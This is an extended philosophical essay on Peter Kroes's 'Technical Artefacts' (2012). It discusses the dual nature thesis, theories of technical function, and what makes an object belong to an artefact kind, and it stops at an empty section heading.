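# Peter Kroes's "Technical Artefacts: Creations of Mind and Matter" (2012)

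## What does Kroes mean by the dual nature of technical artefacts?

A technical artefact is a physical object that people make to serve a practical purpose, such as a screwdriver, a steam engine or a television set. In *Technical Artefacts* (2012), Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, examines how such objects differ from things like rocks and banknotes, and argues that they have a dual nature. Each has a physical structure, which can be described without mentioning what the object is for, and a function, which is what it is for. Physics covers the structure, but the function depends partly on human intentions, so a full account of the object has to refer to people as well as physical structure.

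The book is about 200 pages long. Kroes begins with technical artefacts in general, then covers theories of function, artefact kinds (classes such as screwdrivers or corkscrews) and engineering design. In the last chapter he argues that artefacts have moral significance of their own because of their dual nature. He had been working towards the book in papers since the 1990s.

### The Delft programme

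Kroes took an engineering degree in physics in 1974, wrote a doctoral thesis at Nijmegen on the notion of time in physical theories (1982), and has taught philosophy and ethics mainly to engineering students. At Delft, he and his colleague Anthonie Meijers started a research programme on the dual nature of artefacts, with funding from the Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) laid out four projects, two on how function relates to structure and two on how it relates to the intentions of designers and users.

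Kroes and Meijers started from the idea that people conceive of the world in two ways. In one, physical objects act on each other through causes. In the other, agents represent the world and act in it on purpose. Philosophers of mind have long worried that talk of agents is redundant, because if brain states already cause an arm to rise, the intention to raise it seems to play no further part. Kroes and Meijers thought that artefacts pose a different problem, which is how to fit the two conceptions together, since nobody can understand a screwdriver without both. Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, a commentary on the programme, saw something like the mind-body problem in this, although artefacts have no minds.

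The founders also complained that their fellow philosophers nearly always analysed function in biology, while admitting that the notion had come from designed objects. There was little clear explanation of what it is for a corkscrew to have a function.

### Molecules, screwdrivers and money

An oxygen molecule has no function. Kroes (2001) illustrated this in *Technical Functions as Dispositions* by noting that a car can be good or bad, but it makes no sense to call an oxygen molecule bad, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. Having regular effects does not give an object a function either. The moon's motion around the earth explains the tides, but Kroes (1998) remarked in *Technological Explanations* that this does not give the moon and the earth the function of producing them. A screwdriver does have a function, and if we disregard that function, we are left with a metal rod stuck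 in a lump of wood.

Money also differs from a screwdriver in how it performs its function. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, discusses this contrast as drawn by the philosopher John Searle, whose book *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) tried to explain how institutions fit into a world of particles and forces. People use both a screwdriver and a ten-dollar bill for practical ends, and both have their functions only in relation to people. But the bill works as money because people collectively accept it as money, not because of its physical properties, and almost any kind of object could take its place. The screwdriver works because of its shape and its steel, and collective acceptance could not make a soft material such as butter drive screws.

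Kroes and Meijers had suggested, only as a first impression, a rougher test that technical artefacts are "kickable" and social ones, such as universities or codes of law, are not. Searle's contrast separates the cases better, because a banknote is a social artefact but is also kickable. Computer programs were still hard for Kroes and Meijers to classify, since they seem to share some features with screwdrivers and others with laws.

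### One television set, two descriptions

In his 2001 paper, Kroes describes the function of a television set as transforming an electromagnetic signal into pictures. This is a black-box description because it specifies the input and the output the set should produce, but not how the set works inside. It fits a set with a glass picture tube and one with a flat panel equally well.

The structural description lists an artefact's parts, with their shapes, masses, materials and electrical properties, and says how they are arranged. The laws of physics determine how the whole thing behaves. Strictly, the description should not contain words like "loudspeaker" or "switch", since they indicate what a part is for. Kroes encountered this problem in 1998 with the words "piston" and "valve" in accounts of steam engines. He thought that geometry and material specifications could in principle replace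 them, but that the text would become much more complicated.

Kroes took the functional and structural descriptions of a television set to be logically independent. Nobody can work out from "signal in, pictures out" what the set contains, because many different structures could do that job. A complete inventory of the parts is also not enough to deduce that the set is for watching programmes, because the same structure can serve other purposes, such as holding a door open.

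An artefact's function and structure are also connected, and engineers and philosophers tend to notice different connections. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, observed that to an engineer, a television set's function is obviously related to its structure, because the structure performs the function. Philosophers tend to start from human purposes, since the set is a means only because people have ends. In the second part of the same paper, Kroes (2010) argued that a purely functional description expresses what people expect of the set but omits how it meets that expectation, while a purely structural one describes it only as a physical object. Engineers seldom write either kind. They mix the two vocabularies, and by their standards a complete description includes all the relevant functional and structural properties.

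A purely physical description of a television set is incomplete for engineering. A physicist's list of every particle in the set would omit no physical fact about it, but it would omit the set's relation to its makers and viewers, and with it the standard by which a set with a dead screen counts as broken. That seems enough to support the thesis as a claim about descriptions. But Kroes (2010), in *Engineering and the dual nature of technical artefacts*, gave the thesis both an epistemological sense, about how people know and describe artefacts, and an ontological one, about what artefacts are. The ontological claim is riskier because, even if engineers cannot manage without two vocabularies, the object they describe might have only one nature.

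### Design as the search for a structure

Engineers routinely move from a functional description to a structural one. In Kroes's 1998 account, a design process typically starts with a required function, such as "something to produce moving pictures", and ends with a description of a physical object detailed enough to build. The required function leaves the object's structure as a black box, which the designer has to fill in. Breaking the function down into smaller functions helps, but the designer must still describe a structure that performs each one, because a factory cannot make a component from drawings that specify only what it should do.

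Design is less tidy than the phrase "form follows function" suggests. Requirements conflict, so designers go back and relax some of them, and function and form often take shape together. Even when the requirements are consistent, different designs may satisfy them. Kroes compared this to how more than one scientific theory can fit the same facts.

A technical artefact is the physical realisation of a design, and the structural and functional properties in that design together define what kind of artefact it is. Somebody who crosses a brook on a stone gives it the function of a stepping stone by using it, but the stone would have had the same shape if nobody had ever wanted to cross. Kroes denied in 2010 that engineered structures are "lying around" in this way. The parts of a television set have their shapes and positions because a designer worked out that this arrangement would turn signals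 into pictures. Human intentions are therefore involved when someone uses the set, as with the stone, but also earlier, when someone decides what its structure should be.

The book's chapter on engineering design still treats designing as translating a function into a structure, but Kroes adds some difficulties. Designing depends on reasoning from ends to means, which he finds philosophers and logicians have yet to analyse properly. He focuses on how engineers justify a design when challenged and leaves aside how they came up with it. He also compares formal models of physical and technical systems. Engineers can represent an artefact's physical properties formally fairly easily, but its functional features are hard to represent this way. Kroes attributes this to their being mind-dependent, meaning that they exist only in relation to what people think, intend or do.

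The same chapter discusses a rival view of designing. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) thought that the usual account begins too late because it starts with a required function. In their analysis, designers first specify users' goals and then develop a use plan, the series of actions by which a user is meant to reach a goal with the artefact. Turning functions into structures is then one stage of designing. *From Function to Structure in Engineering Design* stays closer to the usual account. It keeps the passage from function to structure but distinguishes the material structure of the finished object from a formal structure, which consists of the abstract models that engineers make of its parts.

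### From the structure back to the function

A design also has to contain a reason for believing that the thing will work. Kroes called this a technological explanation, which explains an artefact's function in terms of its structure. He tested the idea on the Newcomen engine, which drained mines from about 1712. Steam from a boiler enters a cylinder and the piston rises. The steam valve closes, and a spray of cold water condenses the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushes the piston down. A large beam transfers the force to the pump rods, which rise, and the cycle starts again.

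All of this shows that the engine moves the pump rods up and down, but not that moving them is its function. Suppose somebody couples the beam to a flywheel and uses the engine to drive spinning machines. The boiler, the piston and the physics stay the same, but the engine now has a different function. The old premises therefore did not logically imply the old function.

Kroes also put the gap in logical form. Let *F* be a function and let *S*₁ to *S*ₙ be the structural properties that anything with that function must have:

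*F(x)* → *S*₁*(x)*, …, *S*ₙ*(x)*

Even if an engineer finds that some object *y* has every one of these properties, it does not follow that *F(y)*. That inference would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that an animal is a dog because it has four legs, as dogs do.

Kroes proposed linking structural and functional descriptions through practical reasoning. If running the engine causes the rods to move, then anyone who wants the rods to move can follow the rule "run the engine". This rule makes the engine a means to an end and so gives it a function, but the rule is reliable only because the engine's structure makes the causal claim true. Kroes later became more cautious. In *Coherence of structural and functional descriptions of technical artefacts* (2006), he judged that such practical inferences may be the most important link between the two descriptions, but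 that they cannot fully explain how well the descriptions fit together. In *Structure and Coherence of Two-Model-Descriptions of Technical Artefacts*, Krohs (2009) instead looked for the link in a mapping from the contributions that components make to the physical relations among them.

### Does the explanation contain an "ought"?

Jeroen de Ridder, a philosopher in the same department at Delft, thought the search had gone wrong at the start. In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, de Ridder (2006) attributes the following argument to Kroes. Some explanation must connect an artefact's function with its structure. Function is normative, since a light bulb ought to give light and still has that function after it has burnt out. An explanation of the function must therefore be normative too, which would set it apart from explanations in physics. The wording is partly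 de Ridder's. Kroes never calls the explanation normative in the 1998 paper, and in the paper on dispositions he applies "inherently normative" to functions. Still, Kroes did want a single explanation to start from the structure and arrive at the function, and de Ridder attacks this idea.

He thinks the steam engine example shows only that one explanation does not fit an old model on which explaining means deducing from laws, a model many philosophers had already given up. He finds the argument from rules of action no stronger. An electric guitar can smash a loudspeaker, so the rule "to smash a loudspeaker, use a guitar" is sound, but nobody concludes that guitars are for smashing loudspeakers. Causal knowledge yields a rule for everything an object can do, but it does not single out one of these uses as the object's proper function, the thing it is supposed to do.

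The diagnosis is that Kroes was trying to answer two questions at once: what makes it correct to ascribe a function to an object, and how the object performs that function. De Ridder illustrates the difference with the heart. Someone can explain how a heart pumps blood by examining it. Establishing that its function is to pump blood, and not to make a thumping noise, requires further facts, such as the history of hearts or their contribution to survival. For artefacts, the further facts concern designers and users. The two questions are also separate in ordinary life, since most people know what a television set is for but could not explain how it works. On this view, the "ought" belongs to the function ascription, and whoever explains the mechanism can leave the "ought" to a theory of when such ascriptions are correct.

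Kroes allows an exception for broken artefacts. We can't explain how a broken artefact performs its function, only how it was supposed to, for example by saying that this part should sit here and should have pushed that one. Such explanations do inherit an "ought" from the function ascription, and this "ought" is stronger than mere expectation. A parent whose child always falls asleep in the car may say that the drive ought to work tonight, but only past experience supports this. The claim that the car ought to start when the driver turns the key has more support, because competent engineers designed the car for transport and the law gives its buyer rights against them.

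De Ridder seems right that we can explain how a working engine operates, in terms of steam, vacuum and air pressure, without using an "ought". Kroes himself had separated the claim that the engine moves the rods from the claim that this is what it is for. Most of the dual nature thesis survives, because De Ridder agrees that artefacts have functions, that these functions are normative, and that nobody can read them off the structure alone. But if he is right, no account of the mechanism, however good, will by itself connect the structure to the function. That requires a theory of function, and structure matters there too. A designer may sincerely intend a pile of matchsticks to be a spacecraft, but the intention does not make it one, because matchsticks cannot fly to space.

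## What gives an artefact its function?

The matchstick spacecraft is a problem for anyone who thinks that functions come from people's intentions alone. Many philosophers come close to this view, with good reason. If a corkscrew were for pulling corks regardless of what anyone wanted, a piece of metal would have a purpose of its own. It is less odd to say that the purpose comes from people. But then it is hard to explain why the corkscrew's structure matters. Engineers have the opposite problem, because the structures they look for have to meet people's needs and wants, which are not physical properties of the product.

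In his two-part paper of 2010, Kroes tried to work out what intentions contribute to an artefact's function. He thought philosophers had made the question harder by using "ascription" for two different acts.

### Ascribing a function and assigning one

Kroes distinguishes between ascribing a function to an object and assigning it one, a distinction that comes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If Hansson tells a friend that the object in his violin case is a shoulder rest, he expresses a belief about what it is for. Kroes calls this a function ascription. If Hansson decides to start using a cushion as a shoulder rest, he gives the cushion a new function, which Kroes calls a function assignment. An ascription is true or false, while an assignment can only succeed or fail. An assignment also needs no words, since someone who tries to drive a screw with an object has already assigned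 it the function of driving screws.

Kroes uses the example of an archaeologist studying an excavated tool to show that the person who ascribes a function need not be the person who assigned it. The archaeologist believes that the intentions of the tribe who made and used the tool determined its function. The tribe assigned that function, perhaps interested only in scraping hides. She ascribes a function when she makes a claim based on the evidence, and if she wrongly says the scraper was a ritual object, it does not become one. Because the function depended on the tribe's intentions and not on hers, she can discover it or get it wrong, just as she can with the tool's age.

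One person can do both. The inventor of the first corkscrew assigns it a function by making it and ascribes one when she tells people what it is. Kroes leaves open whether she can be mistaken about its function, given that she knows her own intentions. If functions required assignment by a social group, her word alone would not be enough.

### When we may believe it, and what makes it so

Kroes also separates two kinds of theory. An epistemic theory is about belief, and gives the conditions under which somebody may justifiably ascribe a function. An ontological theory is about what an object's having a function consists in. If φ stands for any activity, such as pumping, their general forms are:

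- **Epistemic:** agent *A* is justified in ascribing the function of φ-ing to object *X* if *A* has justified beliefs that *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ.
- **Ontological:** object *X* has the function of φ-ing, relative to *S*, if *X* satisfies conditions *O*₁, …, *O*ⱼ.

*S* is there because a function may be relative to something else, such as a larger system or a group of users.

If a designer's intentions fix an artefact's function and all trace of those intentions has vanished, the artefact still has a function, but nobody will ever know it. Kroes accepts such cases and asks only that a theory not make functions unknowable in principle, since engineers would have no use for such a theory.

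Kroes argues that only assignments can make functions mind-dependent. An epistemic theory would be circular if it allowed the archaeologist to ascribe a function because she or somebody else had already ascribed it, since the theory was meant to explain what such ascriptions amount to. An ontological theory that appeals to ascriptions would make an object's function depend on people's believing that it has that function, but beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, not create them. Assignments avoid both problems because they are acts. Using or making an object for a purpose can give it a function, much as signing the right documents can bring a company into existence.

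The argument works well for the archaeologist, but it is less clear that it works for the attitude of a whole community. Searle wrote that a thing is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one, and regarding sounds more like believing than doing. Kroes could reply that regarding a thing as a screwdriver counts as an assignment when it helps to make the thing a screwdriver. But then the two acts are harder to distinguish than the cushion example suggests.

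### A theory without people and a theory without physics

Kroes tries out his general forms on two theories that sit at opposite ends of the debate. He adapts one from Robert Cummins, a philosopher who in 1975 analysed functions as contributions to what a larger system can do. On this Cummins-style theory, *X* has the function of φ-ing relative to a system *S* with the capacity to ψ if:

1. *X* is part of *S*;
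2. *X* has the capacity to φ; and
3. *X*'s capacity to φ contributes causally to *S*'s capacity to ψ.

The cold-water spray in a Newcomen engine meets all three conditions. It is part of the engine, it can condense steam, and condensing steam helps the engine move the pump rods. The conditions do not mention people, and an engineer could check each by experiment. So the theory easily meets the demand that functions be knowable.

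The theory yields too many functions. If the boiler also keeps the engine house warm enough to dry the miners' coats, then drying coats is one of its functions, relative to the house. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, present the general difficulty as a dilemma. As with the guitar that can smash a loudspeaker, something has to determine which of an artefact's causal contributions are its functions. If the intentions of designers or users do this, we must again ask whose intentions count. The theory also can't treat a part that has lost its capacity as malfunctioning, because the part then fails the second condition and so has no function.

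Peter McLaughlin's theory, from *What Functions Explain* (2001), bases an artefact's function on an agent's mental states, not on what the object can do. In Kroes's formulation, *X* has the function of φ-ing relative to the mental states of an agent if that agent has mental states that confer the function on *X*. Without agents there would be no purposes, and so no artefact functions. McLaughlin holds that the agent's beliefs need not be true and the desires need not be rational, so the matchstick spacecraft has the function its designer intends.

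Kroes calls McLaughlin's theory permissive, but he argues that it can still allow for false ascriptions of function. Suppose a tribe confers on a stone the function of bringing rain. The tribe may be wrong about rain, but an archaeologist who says what the stone was for still has to be right about the tribe. The absurd result that any ascription is as good as any other follows only if we drop the constraints on her beliefs too. Rain stones also bear on the separate question of whether the theory allows too many functions.

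### Why a function is not like fragility

A defender of the physical approach might say that a function is a disposition, meaning what an object would do in the right circumstances. A fragile glass would break if dropped, and a nutcracker would crack a nut if someone squeezed it around one. The philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who defended a view of this kind in 1987, made the comparison with fragility themselves.

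In his 2001 paper Kroes tested the comparison against Rudolf Carnap's analysis of words like "soluble". Carnap saw that "soluble" cannot simply mean "if it is in water, it dissolves". In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so anything that never went near water would count as soluble. He used two rules instead. Let *W(x,t)* mean that *x* is in water at time *t*, *D(x,t)* that it dissolves then, and *Sol(x)* that it is soluble:

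*W(x,t)* → (*D(x,t)* → *Sol(x)*)

*W(x,t)* → (¬*D(x,t)* → ¬*Sol(x)*)

Something put in water is soluble if it dissolves and not soluble otherwise. The rules don't determine whether a sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water is soluble, although we can infer from other lumps that it would dissolve.

Kroes then wrote the same rules for a copying machine. Let *U(x,t)* mean that someone installs and operates *x* according to its instructions, *P(x,t)* that it produces copies, and *C(x)* that it is a copying machine:

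*U(x,t)* → (*P(x,t)* → *C(x)*)

*U(x,t)* → (¬*P(x,t)* → ¬*C(x)*)

Both rules give wrong answers. Almost any bureaucracy that works as it should produces copies of documents, but a bureaucracy is not a copying machine. The rule does not distinguish a function from a by-product. A copying machine with a paper jam produces no copies, but it is still a copying machine. We say that it is malfunctioning, which we would not say of a sugar lump that fails to dissolve in water.

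The bureaucracy seems to me the better of the two examples.

A fragile glass wrapped in packing is still fragile even though it does not break when dropped, so Carnap's second rule is too simple even for physical dispositions. A defender could say that the jammed machine likewise keeps its capacity but temporarily cannot exercise it. That reply doesn't cover a machine whose motor has burnt out. It also doesn't help with the bureaucracy, which can produce copies but does not have that function, so having even a reliable capacity is not enough for having a function.

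### Kroes's combined theory

In the theory Kroes outlined in 2010, an artefact's function depends both on people having assigned it and on what the object can physically do, and it does not reduce to structure. The theory also covers how claims about function are justified. In Kroes's example, a person is justified in claiming that something is a screwdriver only if they have good reason to believe that an individual or a group assigned it the function of driving screws and that it has suitable physical properties. The archaeologist would therefore need evidence about the tribe and about the tool, such as whether its edge could scrape a hide.

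If every assignment of a function counted, the matchsticks would be a spacecraft. One possible condition is that the person who assigns the function must know, or have good reason to believe, that the object has the required capacity. This avoids the earlier circularity because the beliefs belong to the person who assigns the function, not to the person who later ascribes it. But Kroes does not settle on this condition or any other. Success alone can't be the test, because a coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver, and a television set that doesn't work is still a television set. At this point he has identified the elements of an account, but he says that the hard problem of spelling out the conditions remains. In the 2012 book, Kroes again proposes a theory of functions meant to do justice to both sides of an artefact's nature.

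### Use plans

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who worked in the same Delft programme, explain an artefact's function in terms of its use plan, a series of actions for achieving a goal with it. The plan for making coffee includes pouring water into the pot and putting grounds in the filter, and the percolator has its function relative to that plan. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but its function is to carry people, because only that helps to achieve the goal of the plan its designers passed on.

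Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, state the theory in three conditions. An agent justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ to an object as its function, relative to a use plan and to an account (the agent's supporting evidence), if and only if:

- **I:** the agent believes that the object has the capacity to φ, and that the plan leads to its goals partly because of this capacity;
- **C:** the agent can justify these beliefs on the basis of the account; and
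- **E:** the agent communicated the plan and testified to these beliefs, or received the plan along with testimony that the designer has them.

The letters in ICE stand for intention, causal role and evolution, the three traditions the theory draws on. Like Kroes's theory, it requires both people and physics, but it brings in the physics through the agent's evidence. A buyer who has read the manual may therefore be justified in ascribing a function to a device that, unknown to her, cannot perform it.

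Houkes and Vermaas also use a broad notion of designer, which includes people who work out a new plan for using an artefact. Their examples in *Technical Functions* are Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing; the engineers who adapted it for general communication; and parents who use one to listen in on a sleeping child.

Houkes and Vermaas had claimed that condition I makes functions mind-dependent. Kroes objects that this condition consists of beliefs about what an object can do and what it contributes, and that believing a percolator can heat water does not give it a function any more than it gives it a heating element. He suggests repairing the account by saying that designers assign the function when they select the object for its capacity. The 2004 wording of condition E, which De Ridder quotes, allows this because it requires that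 the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the object for that capacity. The 2009 wording omits selection, though Houkes and Vermaas still mention it when they explain the theory.

Kroes's objection is right about beliefs, and it corrects Houkes and Vermaas about where the mind-dependence of functions comes from. They can accept the correction without giving up much, because functions in their theory are relative to use plans, and a plan exists only because somebody devised it. Even without condition I, then, the theory ties functions to something people do.

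### Histories of reproduction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, the American philosopher Beth Preston holds that an artefact's proper function comes from its ancestry, not from someone assigning it. Plates are for holding food because earlier plates held food well and people kept making them for that reason. She takes this idea from Ruth Millikan, who developed it for both organisms and artefacts. For other uses, such as putting a plate under a potted plant or pressing water out of tofu with a stack of plates, Preston uses Cummins's account of system functions.

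People have intentions when they make plates, but Preston replies that these intentions have a history too. People form the intention to make a plate in cultures that already have plates, so the purpose and the proper function reproduce together, and it makes no sense to ask which came first. This is a real challenge to Kroes, who treats the assignment of a function as its source without asking where the assignment came from.

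Kroes had earlier disagreed with Preston about whether only proper functions set a standard. She thought they did, so that a tyre hung from a tree as a swing is not supposed to be anything in particular. Kroes replied that the tyre can be a good or bad swing, and that an orange crate can be a bad chair because it is dangerous to sit on.

New inventions support Kroes's account. The first zip was not copied from earlier zips, yet it seems to have been for fastening clothes from the start. Kroes can say that its inventor assigned it this function, and Houkes and Vermaas can say that he communicated a plan for using it. Preston has to deny that it had a proper function, and on her account it had no system function either if it did not work.

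Other cases favour Preston. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga describes a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity without anyone in the group intending or noticing it. If people keep making totem poles because of this effect, a theory based on reproduction can count it as a function, but Kroes's theory cannot, because nobody assigned it.

Amulets are a problem for both Preston and Kroes. People wear an eye-shaped charm to ward off the evil eye, but it has never done so. It lacks the successful ancestors that Preston's theory requires and the suitable physical properties that Kroes's requires, yet most people would still say it is for warding off the evil eye. McLaughlin's permissive theory gives the expected answer here, as it does for the rain stone. Artiga uses such cases to argue that a theory should not demand physical support for a function. When scientists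 complain that a homeopathic remedy cannot cure anything, he says, they assume that curing is its function. He thinks the absence of tea bags for travelling to the moon has a simpler explanation, which is that hardly anyone would intend to use a tea bag that way.

Kroes could answer that his theory covers only functions that material objects realise, which would exclude amulets. The remedy is harder to exclude, since a manufacturer makes and sells it for a practical purpose. If saying what a remedy is for only means saying what people want from it, Artiga is right and the physical requirement should go. But for Kroes, to have a function is to be a means to an end, and a remedy that cannot cure is not a means to a cure. On his view, the manufacturer has tried to assign a function and failed.

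### Functions in design software

The difficulty of representing functions formally matters in practice because engineers want to store descriptions of artefacts in databases and work on them with computer-aided design tools. Engineers also disagree about how to define "function". Gerhard Pahl and Wolfgang Beitz, in a standard textbook, apply the word to the relation between a system's inputs and outputs when the system's purpose is to perform a task. Vladimir Hubka and Ernst Eder apply it to processes inside the system. Kroes thinks this disagreement reflects the two sides of functions, with some engineers focusing on the device and others on its users.

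Kroes attributes the software problem to mind-dependence. The combined theory makes this more precise, because it bases a function partly on an assignment, and engineers have no formal treatment of assignments. He therefore expects components deep inside a machine to be easier to treat formally than whole products. For practical purposes, a mathematical relation between input and output may be enough to describe such a component, with the designer's intentions in the background but not entirely absent. For example, a chassis holds other parts in place, and a model that represents it only as a physical barrier to their movement loses some of what engineers mean by "chassis".

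The mind-dependence of functions cannot fully explain why software has trouble reasoning about them. Debts also exist only in relation to people, yet banks have kept them in databases for decades. But banks have explicit rules about which acts create or cancel a debt. Kroes's theory has no such rules yet for assigning functions, because he left the conditions open. Software can store the label "for driving screws", but without those conditions it cannot work out whether the label still applies after an engineer changes the design.

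## What makes an object a screwdriver rather than something used as one?

Even a correct label "for driving screws" does not settle what an object is. Someone without a screwdriver may turn a screw with a coin, and while she does so the coin is for driving screws, but it is still a coin. In the first part of his 2010 paper, Kroes therefore separates two properties, again writing φ for any activity:

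- **Function:** *X* is for φ-ing.
- **Kind:** *X* is a φ-er, a member of an artefact kind such as screwdrivers.

Kroes assumes that every φ-er is for φ-ing, but that something can be for φ-ing without being a φ-er. The conditions for belonging to a kind must then include all the conditions for having its function, plus at least one more, which is difficult to find. He relates this contrast to the familiar distinction between proper and accidental functions, since turning screws is only an accidental function of a coin. But this mostly renames the problem, because we still need to know what makes a function proper.

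### A telephone, a television and a coin

An obvious proposal is that successfully assigning a function to an object makes it a member of the corresponding kind. Kroes tests this on three cases in the second part of the paper.

Suppose someone tries to staple papers with his telephone. By trying, he assigns it the function of a stapler, but the papers stay loose. We would not want to say that the telephone is now a stapler, or even that it has a stapler's function. So assigning a function to an object seems to give it that function only if the assignment succeeds.

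Next he turns on his television set to watch a programme, but nothing happens because the on/off switch is broken. Kroes treats turning it on as another implicit assignment of a function, here producing pictures, and it fails just as the telephone's did. The object is still a television set, although a malfunctioning one, so an object can be a television set even when the assignment fails.

When someone assigns a coin the function of turning a screw, the coin has the physical capacity to do it and the screw turns, but nobody has made a screwdriver. So neither successful use nor the right physical capacity is enough to make an object a screwdriver.

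The coin seems decisive, but the television is less clear. The viewer assigns it a function this evening, but its designers and builders assigned it one earlier, and their assignment may have succeeded for years. Someone who thinks success is necessary could say that only the makers' assignment matters. A better counterexample would be a set that left the factory with a dead switch. It has never shown a picture, but the buyer returns it to the shop as a defective television. A defender could reply that other sets of the same design work. That may be right, but it makes the design matter rather than anyone's success with this particular object.

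The broken television is also a problem for Kroes's own outline, under which we may call something a screwdriver only if we have good reason to think it has suitable physical properties. If "suitable" means able to do the job, a repairer who knows that a television is broken could not justifiably call it a television. "Suitable" has to mean something weaker, such as having roughly the structure that the design specifies.

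### When failure is malfunction

A telephone that fails as a stapler does not malfunction, and there is nothing to repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "malfunction" seems appropriate only when an artefact fails to perform its proper function. An object can therefore be bad at something without malfunctioning. Kroes allows that an orange crate can be a bad chair, and he could equally call the telephone a bad stapler.

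According to the same entry, theories that base functions on intentions have difficulty with this distinction. If intentions alone establish functions, the intention of the person with the coin should count as much as that of the person who designed the television, unless the two intentions differ in some relevant way. Kroes needs such a difference, and the obvious candidate is that one person only uses an object while the other decides how to make one.

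### Using, making and regarding

Searle held that a thing is a screwdriver because people use it as one, make it as one or regard it as one, but he also thought that its being a screwdriver is an objective fact. Kroes complained in *Screwdriver Philosophy* and again in 2010 that Searle does not explain why a coin stays a coin.

The complaint is fair for "use". "Made" works better, since the mint made the coin to be money and the factory made the television to show pictures. With "regard", the answer depends on who regards the object as a screwdriver and for how long. Someone who borrows a coin for one screw does not regard it as a screwdriver, but a family that has kept an old coin in the toolbox for thirty years might. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Miller drew on Kroes's criticism and argued that Searle's general account suits neither technical objects like levers nor institutional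 ones like coins.

Searle's defenders could drop "use" and rely on making, but then they would have to say what counts as making a thing of a certain kind. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom: somebody who intends to make a chair pushes some dirt into a little pile and announces that it is a chair, but he has not made one.

### Thomasson's theory of makers

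The philosopher Amie Thomasson has a more exact version of the idea that making is what counts. In Thomasson (2003), *Realism and Human Kinds*, an object belongs to an artefact kind *K* only if:

1. it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a *K*;
2. its maker has a substantive concept of what *K*s are, which largely matches that of earlier makers, if there were any; and
3. the maker intends to realise this concept by giving the object the features relevant to being a *K*.

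Her theory sorts Kroes's cases correctly. Nobody at the mint intended to make a screwdriver, or at the telephone factory a stapler. A television with one bad switch can still result from a largely successful intention, but the pile of dirt cannot. "Largely" is vague, but perhaps it should be, because there is no obvious point where a set stops being a television between having a bad switch, when it still is one, and having been through a crusher, when it probably isn't.

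Thomasson gives function a smaller role than Kroes does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she later objected to the assumption that our concepts of artefact kinds concern only intended function. Words like "tripod" and "armchair" also indicate an object's shape or parts. Other features concern how people are supposed to treat the object. Sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but it is normal to wash the sponge and throw the towel away.

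The theory is harder to apply to mass production, because a worker who fits switches all day may have only a vague concept of a television. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, notes that theories based on an author's intentions use "author" broadly, to cover designers, inventors, builders and producers. Kroes has less difficulty here because he starts from designs, so it matters little what the worker thinks he is making if he follows the drawings.

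Thomasson also concludes that makers are protected from certain kinds of ignorance and error about an artefact kind, because their concepts help to determine what that kind is. On this view, the inventor of the first corkscrew cannot be wrong in calling it a corkscrew, provided her assignment meets the required conditions, whatever those turn out to be. Other people, such as archaeologists, can still be wrong about what kind of object it is.

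This protection is limited because the inventor knows what she meant to make but may not know whether she has largely succeeded. If her device turns out to be useless with corks, Thomasson's first condition may not hold, in which case her claim was false.

### Could Robinson Crusoe invent a new kind of tool?

Thomasson's phrase "if there were any" allows for a maker with no predecessors. Kroes mentions as a possible view, but does not adopt, the idea that kinds must be assigned by a social group. On that view, Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could not create a new kind of technical artefact.

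In *The bootstrapped artefact*, Schyfter (2009) defends a view of this sort. He was responding to the Delft programme, in a set of 2006 papers on the dual nature of artefacts, and not to Kroes's later book. He objects that these philosophers used function to explain what artefacts are and how people should use them, without explaining function itself as something social.

Schyfter borrows a classification from the philosopher Martin Kusch. A cat belongs to a natural kind, and would go on living even if everyone started calling it a table lamp. Leadership is a social kind, because a group's leader stops being its leader once the members stop treating her as one. Artefacts fall in between. The metal in a waiter's corkscrew would exist whatever people said or did, but it is a corkscrew only because people keep calling it one and using it as one. One person could not keep it a corkscrew if everyone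 else decided to call it a handsaw.

He explains standards in the same way. A corkscrew that tears the cork apart may still let the wine flow, but it is a bad corkscrew because people dislike drinking bits of cork. A waiter can also misuse a good corkscrew, for example by opening the bottle before the guests have seen the label. In Schyfter's account, a function becomes a proper function when enough members of the group recognise it as one.

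The torn cork example is persuasive, since the mechanics of pulling a cork do not determine how much debris is acceptable. Schyfter's argument about kinds is weaker. He imagines a collection of metal pieces with broadly similar physical properties. People call only some of them "waiter's corkscrews" and use only those to open wine. If they add another piece to that group, it becomes a waiter's corkscrew too. But this works because he has stipulated that the pieces are alike. If people added a soup spoon, they could call it a corkscrew, but they would struggle to open wine with it.

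Schyfter does not deny that matter is important, but he says that an object's physical construction is never sufficient to make it an artefact. Marcel Scheele, in one of the Delft papers Schyfter criticises, says that social considerations are not sufficient to determine function. Both claims can be true, and Kroes would accept both. The remaining dispute is over whether structure helps to define the kind or is only the material that social practice works on.

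Suppose Crusoe builds a new sort of goat trap. It can jam, he can repair it, and he can build a second one to the same pattern and find that it works less well. None of this seems to require another person. But if he forgets how he meant the trap to work and starts setting it differently, nobody can tell him that he is doing it wrong. Crusoe is also not a very good test of what a solitary person can do, because he grew up among people who had traps.

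Kroes's distinction between function and kind allows a compromise. Crusoe could give the trap its function by himself, but the trap would belong to a kind only once other people were involved. An engineer's first working prototype would then not belong to the kind either, even if thousands of later copies had the same structure and did the same job. This is awkward for a philosophy of engineering, and a good reason to accept that a lone inventor can found a kind.

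### Adding structure to the definition

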